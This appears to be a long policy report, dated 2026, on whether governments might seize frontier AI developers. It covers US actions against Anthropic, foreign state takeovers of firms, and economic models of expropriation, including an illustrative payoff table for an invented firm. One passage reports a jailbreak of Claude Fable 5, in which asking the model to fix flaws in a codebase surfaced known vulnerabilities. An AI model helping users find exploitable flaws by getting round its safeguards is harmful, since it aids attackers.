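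The statutes cannot explain the disagreement about free speech. Lin thought the government had acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the majority in Washington thought it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Each reading is plausible for some of the measures. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems, the measure the appeals court was reviewing. It does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor should have to give it up for unrelated work.

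The two rulings can therefore both stand, at least in principle. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them, while the California ruling blocks the federal ban and the boycott.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The court had still not answered on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant a rehearing. Morse notes that the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. This is limited evidence because it doesn't show how often the full court leaves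 such rulings alone, and appeals courts turn down most requests for rehearing by the full court.

A defence bill under discussion in Congress in July included language that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

### Voluntary access, then a shutdown

While the Pentagon case was in court, the White House was working on a general policy for new models. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly heard from technology leaders including his former AI adviser, David Sacks (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

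Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can consult officials about who those partners should be. The order gave agencies 60 days to design this framework. The section of the order that sets out the framework explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

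Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate their models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) regards the new framework as voluntary in form but points to the institutions it creates, including the NSA's tests and a review period before release. Voluntary access is not coercion, but a later government that wanted to make the review compulsory would already have most of the institutions and procedures it needed.

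The promise about licensing also applied only to the framework, so it did not limit what the Commerce Department could do under export law. The department acted ten days later.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, which went to a much smaller group. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Stan (2026) explains in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody. Stan describes this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

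The government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

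Anthropic objected that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, nobody could release a new frontier model. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

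Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the directive contained no technical evidence to compare with its account. Even so, the remedy did not fit the reported danger. A jailbreak that helps people hack is just as dangerous when an American uses it, yet the order was aimed at foreigners, and American users would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart. Officials probably used export controls because they were fast, not because nationality was the issue. Taking part in voluntary testing had not protected the company either, although the US government was among those who tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

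Hale (2026), in *'Way out of line'*, reported a lawsuit against the government over the restrictions on 24 June. The Commerce Department eventually lifted them. According to Fortune (2026), a letter of 26 June cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but did not mention a change for Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) dates the end of the controls to the evening of 30 June, and customers got Fable back the next day.

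Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The remark is vague, but if it means that Anthropic changed the model to get it back on sale, the directive went from a compelled halt to something closer to compelled production.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI that month to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Because this was a request, it would count as voluntary under the rule that Anderson-Samways and Delaney use for contracts. But a request is harder to refuse when the government has just shut down a competitor's best product.

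### Shares for the public

On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, saying, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." Lichtenberg connects the remark to growing hostility to AI among Trump's own supporters, and to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had argued a few days earlier for a 50 per cent public stake. A plan for a 5 per cent stake, attributed to OpenAI's Sam Altman, emerged in July.

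These proposals differ in how much control they would give the government, as well as in the value of the stake. At a valuation of $1 trillion, which investors were discussing for both OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, 5 per cent would be worth $50 billion and 50 per cent $500 billion. With half of the votes, the government could block any ordinary shareholder resolution and would need the support of only one small shareholder to pass its own, but it could do neither with 5 per cent.

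The plans also differ in how many developers would consent. OpenAI can give away its own shares, but Altman's plan covered the whole industry, and any developer that did not want to take part would have to be forced by law to transfer shares, however small the percentage. Sanders's plan would force nearly every developer to do so.

By early December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly agreed to give the government a stake. The Trump administration has taken stakes in other companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants the government had already promised. The leading AI developers were not waiting for grants on that scale, so officials would have to offer them something else or threaten them. After June, a threat to send another export letter would be plausible.

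### The "potential nationalization" clause

On 29 September 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose tasks would include developing options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise".

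The clause only asks officials for proposals, which Congress would then have to turn into law. It would not itself authorise nationalisation. Other parts of the bill would have a more immediate effect. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to join the programme and give the Energy Department its code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the model, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Writing compelled access into statute would remove most of the doubt about whether the DPA covers weights.

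The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee, and it has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

### The argument over public ownership

The fullest case for nationalization in 2026 came from the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They start from the economics. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses most of its value within months. The leading models are similar, which keeps prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models only a few months behind. The companies might therefore never make a profit, even though many people find their products useful.

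If investors reach that conclusion, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic and split them. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, with Congress overseeing it, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities. They expect public labs to be more open about their models, carry no advertising, use only properly licensed training data and waste less on competing training runs. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

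The plan's main weakness is retaining staff. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers civil service salaries and let anyone who objects leave. They accept that private labs might still pay much more, so the government could end up with the buildings and outdated model weights but few of the researchers. Their argument is strongest if the whole industry fails at once, because researchers would then have no better-paid jobs to go to. But a takeover in that case would hardly be a seizure, since the owners of a bankrupt company usually want to sell.

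Schneier and Sanders's hope that public ownership would align models with "democratic values" also looks doubtful after the events of February. The officials who demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are the same ones who would have run it if it had been nationalized. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to supervise the labs, but Congress had not stopped the ban or the boycott.

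In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for confiscation, which would avoid paying investors for a collapsing business. Confiscation would also conflict with the government's constitutional duty to pay for property it takes, unless the shares were already worthless. In that case, it would differ little from a rescue.

Opponents of nationalization tend to cite competition. In November 2025 Sacks, who was then still advising Trump, ruled out a federal bailout for AI, saying that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. This is a good answer if one company gets into trouble, but it doesn't cover the case Schneier and Sanders describe, in which investors lose faith in all of them together, or a government that acts out of fear for national security.

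Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has a more general objection. He is best known for defending "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can show that they would do serious harm. State ownership is close to the opposite, because a single owner would decide which experiments went ahead. The principle is persuasive for most software, where mistakes are small and companies can correct them, but less so for AI, whose own developers warn of irreversible disasters. People who accept those warnings will think that the burden of proof has already been met.

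So the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Schneier and Sanders worry about who benefits from AI, while Sacks and Thierer worry about who makes better products. Neither concern has much to do with the government's actions in 2026, which were about control over how the military could use a model and who could have access to one.

### How much of this was seizure?

| Date | Measure | Form of coercion | Result |
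|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Duty to report large training runs | Legal compulsion, milder than compelled access | In force until January 2025 |
| February 2026 | Threat to use the DPA on Anthropic | Compelled access, possibly production | Not carried out |
| February–March 2026 | Federal ban, boycott and supply-chain designation | None; refusal to buy, and pressure on others | Ban and boycott blocked; Pentagon exclusion upheld, rehearing requested |
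| 2 June 2026 | Access before release | None; voluntary | Order signed |
| 12 June 2026 | Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Compelled halt | Both models offline; all controls lifted after 18 days |
| June–July 2026 | Proposals for public stakes | Forced transfer, if a company objected | No known deal |

Only the June directive comes near the definition of seizure. Without Anthropic's consent, the government controlled an important part of its operations for 18 days by deciding who could use its best models. Anthropic kept its weights, managers and other products, and could still train new models.

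The directive would fail most of the tests applied to Halden. The government owned no part of Anthropic, did not manage it and could not start or stop its training runs. It did override the directors on one release, so whether the directive meets the board test is arguable, as it was for Halden in March. A forecaster would therefore count one event in 2026 if any binding order to stop selling a model qualifies, and none if the definition requires ownership or lasting control.

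Nearly all the coercion fell on one company that had quarrelled with the administration, so it is harder to say what this record implies for other developers. If the quarrel was the cause, a more compliant developer has less to fear, but the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 suggests that compliant developers can face pressure too. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's business when Anthropic would not accept its terms, and four months later officials still wanted a say in who could use GPT-5.6.

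## How do other governments take control of technology firms today?

In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from selling two models for 18 days but left its managers in charge. Several other governments have recently gone further by taking away shareholders' votes, reportedly confining founders to the country and making owners sell at half price. Few of the firms train AI models, but the cases show which methods governments now choose.

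### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech had owned it since 2019, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive. The United States put Wingtech on an export blacklist in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, it extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, including Nexperia.

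The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for keeping essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used it before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), Karremans could also block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs issued order against Nexperia over governance concerns* mentions signs that the chief executive had transferred assets and intellectual property to a foreign entity.

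The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run, suspended Zhang Xuezheng on 1 October after some of Nexperia's other executives complained to it. Within a week it had also appointed a temporary director and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. One of its concerns was a conflict of interest, because Zhang had made Nexperia order wafers from another company he owned.

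In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal denies that this was expropriation. Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares and has lost only its majority of the votes while the case lasts. The court adds that the minister's order played no role in its decision, which may well be true, since the executives' complaint was serious enough to justify a hearing. Even so, the order and the court's measures together took Nexperia out of its owner's control without the Dutch state buying any shares.

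China retaliated on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary from exporting its products. About 70 per cent of Nexperia's chips went through China for final assembly and testing, so carmakers soon ran short, and Honda cut production in North America. Exports resumed after the United States and China reached a trade deal, as IO+'s *Chips shortage averted Netherlands invokes Availability Act* reports. On 19 November, 50 days after issuing the order, Karremans suspended it and called this "a constructive step", according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

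In February 2026 the court upheld its measures and ordered a full investigation. Chinese pressure had helped change the minister's policy, but the minister could not call off the court case.

By then Nexperia had in effect split in two. Wingtech controls the Chinese plants, and the court-appointed officials control the rest. Each side is suing in its own country. A court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets and its stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). In November Nexperia demanded $2 billion from Wingtech, its founder and two of the Chinese entities for building a separate supply chain, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

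On 11 November 2026 the Dutch Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop interfering in Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. In one of them, Wingtech demanded all the shares in Nexperia free of charge if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Wingtech says fines for disobeying could reach €300 million (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). It plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China, for reasons given in Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

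The ruling also lets the officials look for investors willing to buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials had already proposed a structure called "Two Circles", in which it would keep the Chinese companies and outsiders would take control of everything else. The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate Wingtech or preparing to sell a majority stake, but they argue that giving control back would endanger the company because of export controls in several of the countries where it operates. If they are right, Wingtech seems unlikely to regain control, and a temporary measure could end in a forced transfer of shares.

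### Gazprom Germania and British Steel

Germany had used a similar method in 2022 on Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of Russia's state gas company that traded gas and owned the country's largest gas storage site. On 1 April, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom announced that it was giving up the business. An obscure Russian company had acquired it without the approval that German law requires and ordered its liquidation. On 4 April the economy ministry appointed the federal network regulator as trustee of Gazprom Germania. The trustee took over the shareholders' voting rights and could dismiss managers, but the Russian side kept ownership of the shares.

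The German government at first wanted only control of Gazprom Germania, and meant the trusteeship to last six months. In May, however, Russia imposed sanctions on the company and stopped supplying it, so it had to buy replacement gas at crisis prices. Germany lent the company billions of euros and renamed it SEFE. In November the government took full ownership, largely because the company could not survive Russia's retaliation without public money.

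In April 2025, the British government took control of British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe to keep it from closing. Jingye, the company's Chinese owner, said the plant was losing £700,000 a day. Jingye had stopped ordering enough raw material to keep the two blast furnaces going, and a blast furnace is very hard to restart once it goes cold. The government recalled Parliament from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April, and Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the same day. The Act lets ministers tell a steelmaker how to run its plant and send officials in by force if it refuses. Anyone who disobeys faces up to two years in prison. Officials arranged deliveries of coal and iron ore, while Jingye remained the owner.

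All three companies had foreign owners, as did the American companies that the US government kept longest after the Second World War. In each case the government acted because it thought the owner was about to move, liquidate or shut down something the country needed. None of the three had refused to sell to the government, so a takeover can happen without a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. If a developer planned to move its researchers and weights abroad, its case would be more like Nexperia's.

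The British case also weakens any forecast that treats the lack of a suitable statute as a barrier to takeover. The Act applies only to steel, but Parliament passed it in one day and could pass a similar one as quickly for an AI laboratory in London with an American parent.

### How Beijing controls private firms

The Chinese government has broader powers over companies and usually exercises them more quietly. The best-known exception is Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of the internet company Alibaba. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, the authorities halted Ant's stock market listing, two days before it was due to sell about $34 billion of shares. *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) treats this as punishment for the speech. The regulators also had a legitimate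 worry, because Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans while other lenders carried nearly all the risk.

They then made Ant reorganise as a financial company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 per cent. Regulators fined the group roughly $1 billion that July. The state never took over Ant itself, though a company owned by the city of Hangzhou acquired 10 per cent of its consumer-lending business.

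Officials can also gain a say in a company by buying a very small stake with special rights. In 2021 a firm owned by state bodies, including a fund belonging to the internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A 5 per cent stake in an American developer that carried only ordinary votes could therefore give officials less influence than this 1 per cent stake.

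Communist Party committees give the Chinese state another way to influence companies. Chinese law requires companies to let party members organise, and party rules call for a branch wherever three or more members work. In state-owned companies, the committee considers major decisions before the board does. Its influence in private firms varies widely, but even a weak committee can tell officials what managers are planning.

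An article in The Cairo Review argues that Beijing seldom needs to seize an AI developer because it has methods like these. A takeover could also destroy what makes the developer valuable. Chinese laboratories need elite engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment, and one that answered mainly to bureaucrats might lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with plenty of state computing power. The article therefore predicts that Beijing will influence its developers through state data centres, procurement, standards and testing requirements, and will try tighter licensing and direct instructions before formal expropriation. The main danger it identifies is that state control will gradually become heavy enough to stifle the industry.

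### Passports and the sale of Manus

Travel restrictions on researchers are a good test of this argument because they are much more coercive than procurement or standards. The reports about them vary in quality. The first concerned DeepSeek, which had only about 130 employees at the time and whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in early 2025. Insiders said employees working on its models had to hand in their passports, but The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* does not establish whether the company or the government imposed the rule.

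Later reports suggest more clearly that the state was behind the travel restrictions. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that China had long held the passports of academics and managers of state companies, but that applying such limits to private AI firms was new. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that researchers were giving their passports to their employers, which may explain why it was unclear from the first reports who was responsible. InternetUA, citing Bloomberg, reported that the restrictions were extended in September to the spouses and children of some executives.

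These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and no official list of the people affected is public. But on 15 September China put into force published rules that allow exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security". AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that breaking the rules on technology exports can also lead to a ban. So there is little doubt that the state now claims this power, even if the reports about passports at DeepSeek in 2025 are wrong.

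The Manus case explains some of the urgency. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. It was founded in China, but in the summer of 2025 it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and that December Meta bought it for about $2 billion. Chinese officials soon opened a review. In March 2026 they called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and afterwards told them they could not leave the country.

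Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) and Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) both repeat a single Financial Times report, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. The report is fairly credible, since Beijing often bars people from leaving while it investigates them. Xiao and Ji could still travel inside China, but they were based in Singapore, so attending a meeting left them unable to go home, much as it did the uranium chemist Nikolaus Riehl in 1945.

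On 27 April China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. The published order was one sentence long, gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The law firm O'Melveny, in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), says this was the first time China had reversed a completed deal under its security rules for foreign investment. The firm thinks officials referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company so that the move to Singapore would make no difference.

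When China ordered Meta to reverse its $2 billion purchase of Manus, the investors had already been paid and Manus employees were working inside Meta, but Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the business back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). Beijing couldn't enforce its order in California, but it had leverage through the two founders and through Chinese advertisers, who provided about a tenth of Meta's revenue.

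### Does China steer firms instead of seizing them?

These cases support the argument in one respect, because the Chinese state did not take ownership of Ant, DeepSeek or Manus, although it could have found a legal basis for doing so. In 2018, however, regulators did take over Anbang, a private insurer that had bought hotels and companies around the world with borrowed money, and a court sentenced its chairman to 18 years in prison. But Anbang was a danger to the financial system, and its value did not depend on a few hundred researchers who might leave.

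Steering failed with Manus, which left China and sold itself to an American buyer before anyone stopped it. Beijing then had to use open coercion to reverse the sale, and it has since been closing off ways for companies to leave. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but transferring the underlying technology abroad would need more oversight. Washington had done nearly the reverse in June, when it cut off foreigners' online access to Anthropic's models.

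The argument is also hard to disprove, because almost any measure short of taking ownership can count as steering. But a state can seize people as well as companies, and a researcher barred from leaving the country is already partly under its control. Expropriating a laboratory would not secure its staff. An exit ban at least keeps them away from foreign employers, though it cannot make them work hard. It may also persuade ambitious students to leave before they become important enough to need permission, a risk that Bloomberg's September report raises.

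Beijing rarely seizes AI companies, but it does not rely on mild methods. The cases also don't show how it would respond if a developer refused a military demand, which is the situation that matters most for a forecast. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have refused one the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and Ma lost control of his company after only criticising regulators.

### Yandex

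Russia has forced many foreign owners to sell since it invaded Ukraine. The parent company of Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and trains its own language models, was registered in the Netherlands, so the sale of Yandex fell under Russia's rules for sellers from "unfriendly" countries. At the time, those sellers needed government approval and had to accept at least 50 per cent off the assessed value.

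The state already had some influence over Yandex. A foundation set up in 2019 held a special share that let it block certain deals, such as the transfer of important intellectual property. In 2022 Yandex sold its news service to VK, a state-controlled internet company. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, had left Russia years earlier. He resigned as chief executive in June 2022, when the European Union imposed sanctions on him, and condemned the invasion of Ukraine in August 2023.

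In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold all of the company's Russian business for about $5 billion, roughly half its market value. The buyers were a group of Russian investors that included Yandex managers and a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil. The Russian state took no majority stake, so a forecasting question only about state ownership would have resolved as no.

The parent kept a data centre in Finland, several small businesses and about 1,300 employees, many of them engineers who had left Russia. It renamed itself Nebius, with Volozh in charge, and began renting out computing power for AI. In September 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17 billion. Russia kept the search engine, the customers and most of the staff, but the people who left built a business that the Russian buyers could not have built, because Western export controls kept them from buying the best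 chips.

### Speed, ownership and retaliation

| Case | Legal form | How quickly | Owner or founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia | Emergency order, then court measures | Chief executive suspended in a day; still in court after 14 months | Owner lost its votes but kept title |
| Gazprom Germania | Trusteeship | Three days; state ownership after seven months | Owner lost its votes, then its shares |
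| British Steel | New statute | One day | Owner lost control of operations but kept title |
| Ant Group | Halted listing, then supervised restructuring | Ten days to halt the listing; over two years to change control | Founder kept shares but lost control |
| Manus | Order to reverse a sale | Four months to the order; over three more to comply | Founders reportedly barred from leaving |
| Yandex | Sale under exit rules | Over two years from the invasion | Owners sold at about half price; founder stayed abroad |

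Governments took control within days when they thought an asset was about to disappear, but changing who owned it took months or years. A forecast with a short deadline should therefore give much more weight to emergency orders and appointed managers than to expropriation.

Only Gazprom Germania ended up in state ownership. The table lists only well-known interventions, so one case in six is not a base rate. All three European interventions would pass a test based on power to override the board, but only one would pass a test based on majority ownership.

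Founders fared worse where officials could reach them in person. Jack Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months after Chinese regulators halted Ant Group's listing. Zhang Xuezheng lost his job as chief executive of Nexperia, and Yandex's Arkady Volozh was already outside Russia.

Retaliation depended on what the other government could withhold. China could withhold the output of Nexperia's factories and Russia could withhold gas, and both did so within weeks. British Steel was losing money and mostly served British customers, so China had no comparable way to pressure the British government and did little beyond complaining. Russia has also retaliated with seizures. In April 2023 it put the Russian power plants of Germany's Uniper and Finland's Fortum under temporary state management, which it presented as a response to seizures of Russian assets abroad.

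## What makes a government seize a firm instead of buying from it or regulating it?

Seizing a firm is usually an expensive way to get something from it. The government may have to pay the owners, fight them in court and run a business it does not understand, when a contract or an order might have been enough. Economists and political scientists have studied why governments do it anyway since the 1970s, mostly by looking at foreign-owned mines, plantations and oil companies in developing countries. Their results therefore apply better to governments dealing with foreign investors than to the US government dealing with an American developer.

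### Sunk investments

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon called the basic problem the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company digs, it can invest elsewhere, so a government that wants a mine offers low taxes and few conditions. Once the mine is working, the company cannot move it, the ore is proven, and local engineers are learning to operate it. The government can then demand better terms, or take the mine if it can manage without the company.

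The Venezuelan government's share of oil profits rose from around 50 per cent between 1943 and 1958 to 94 per cent in 1974, the year before it nationalized the industry. In Algeria, local staff gradually replaced foreign experts. At independence in 1962, only 9 of the oil industry's 571 managers and engineers were Algerian. By 1971, when the government took majority control of the French oil companies, 970 out of 1,351 were.

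Stephen Kobrin, who studied multinational companies, counted expropriations in developing countries from 1960 to 1979, and other researchers later extended the count. He counted "acts", each defined as the forced divestment of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Peru's seizure of the huge International Petroleum Company and Sri Lanka's seizure of 233 tea estates therefore each count as one act. The definition includes sales under threat, even to private buyers, so it would cover a sale like Yandex's.

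Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, gives a total of 598 acts between 1960 and 1985. Most of them came in the 1970s, and the number fell sharply after 1980. Kobrin had suggested four reasons for the decline:

1. Governments had already nationalized nearly all the most sensitive industries, such as oil and mining, by 1976.
2. Memories of colonial rule were fading.
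3. Officials had become capable of regulating foreign companies.
4. Governments with large debts needed foreign capital.

Kobrin thought the third reason mattered most. If that is right, AI developers are fairly safe in any country with competent regulators. But if governments stopped mainly because they had run out of oil fields and mines to take, the low rate of seizures since 1980 is poor evidence about a new strategic industry still in private hands.

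Later events give some support to the second possibility. Minor (1994) found that the decline continued until 1992 and thought a revival unlikely in the near future. But expropriations rose again from the mid-1990s, and in 2007 Venezuela forced ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips to abandon investments worth billions of dollars. Kennedy had been less confident than Minor and warned that Argentina was taking a serious political risk by privatizing its state oil company, YPF. Twenty years later Argentina seized a majority of YPF from its Spanish owner.

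### Why not just tax the company?

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2008), in *Цены на нефть и риск национализации* ("Oil prices and the risk of nationalization"), tried to explain why some governments that want more money from an oil company seize it instead of raising its taxes. A tax that rose with the oil price would give the state its share and still leave the company a reason to invest. But the government is a party to this deal and also enforces it, as they wrote in a VoxEU column. The company can rely only on the government's interest in future revenue and any checks on its power.

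In one model of oil nationalization, a government that leaves the company alone collects taxes now and in later years. If it seizes the company, it gets all of this year's oil revenue, takes a fixed loss from things like broken treaties and sanctions, and then runs the fields itself, less efficiently. A price spike raises this year's revenue much more than later years' revenue. Above some price, the government gains more by seizing the company, even though it knows it will produce less oil afterwards. Seizures are rarer when prices are stable, the loss from breaking promises is large, the government is patient, and it is bad at producing oil.

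They tested this on 149 countries between 1955 and 2003, 40 of which had a total of 98 expropriations. They measured each year's price shock as the gap between the actual oil price and the price predicted from the year before and the long-run trend. They then fitted a logit model, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no event.

An oil price twice as high as predicted multiplies the odds of expropriation by about 3.5 (the coefficient on the price shock was 1.79, and e^(1.79 × ln 2) ≈ 3.5). Countries expropriated oil companies in about 1.8 per cent of the country-years in the data, so a shock of that size would raise the chance to about 6 per cent. Going from the weakest constraints on the executive to the strongest, on a scale of 1 to 7, cuts the odds by almost two-thirds (the coefficient was −0.17 per point).

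The evidence on prices is weaker than the 5,060 observations make it seem, because every country faces the same oil price and the data therefore contain fewer than 50 separate price shocks. Most of the expropriations also came in one turbulent decade. In a simple comparison by the same economists, prices averaged about 6 per cent above the prediction in years with expropriations and 8 per cent below it in years without, but the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The estimate for constraints also shrinks to −0.07 when they control for literacy, though it recovers when they add national income. The published version, *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), finds both effects even when it compares each country only with itself, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects lasting differences between countries.

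### When does seizure pay?

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for any firm. A state gains from seizure when

(1 − *L*) × *V* − *C* − *P* > *B*

A state gains more by seizing a firm than by buying from it or regulating it when *V*(1 − *L*) − *C* − *P* > *B*. Here *V* is what full control of the firm would be worth to the state if the firm kept working as well as before, and *L* is the share of that value lost because staff resign or progress slows. *C* is compensation to the owners, and *P* is the political damage, including court cases and frightened investors. *B* is what the state could get by contract or order, after paying for it. Seizure is therefore the better option only if *L* is less than 1 − (*B* + *C* + *P*) ÷ *V*.

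Halden, the hypothetical developer, has a commercial business worth $400 billion (all figures here are invented). Full control of its models would be worth another $500 billion to the state for security purposes, so *V* is $900 billion. If the state seized the firm, the owners would get $400 billion, and the political cost would be equivalent to $100 billion. Contracts and orders already give the state half of the security value, or $250 billion.

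If the takeover destroyed 10 per cent of Halden's value, the state would keep $810 billion and pay $500 billion, leaving $310 billion, which is $60 billion more than it would get from the contract. If the takeover destroyed 30 per cent, the state would be left with $130 billion, which is $120 billion less than the contract. The two options are worth the same to the state if the takeover destroys about 17 per cent of Halden's value.

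| Situation (invented figures, $ billion) | *V* | *C* | *P* | *B* | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden cooperates | 900 | 400 | 100 | 250 | 17% |
| Halden refuses most government work | 900 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 39% |
| Security value doubles; Halden cooperates | 1,400 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 29% |
| Commercial business collapses; Halden cooperates | 550 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 27% |

With these numbers, a refusal increases the appeal of seizure more than doubling the security value does, because a cooperative Halden would share half of the extra value with the state anyway. A commercial collapse also makes seizure more attractive, because the state no longer has to pay full price for a business it is likely to damage.

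Nobody knows how large *L* would be for an AI developer. Oil output fell sharply after Mexico nationalized its industry in 1938 and after Iran did so in 1951. Paasha Mahdavi, a political scientist writing for SAIS ISEP, an energy policy institute at Johns Hopkins University, finds that governments collect more revenue when their national oil companies run production. He also notes that other researchers have found that efficiency and extraction fall over time.

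For AI, the nearest evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. This suggests that a loss of staff far above 39 per cent is possible. But the employees had a job offer from a rich competitor, and a government could discourage such offers. Many were also protecting the value of shares they hoped to sell soon.

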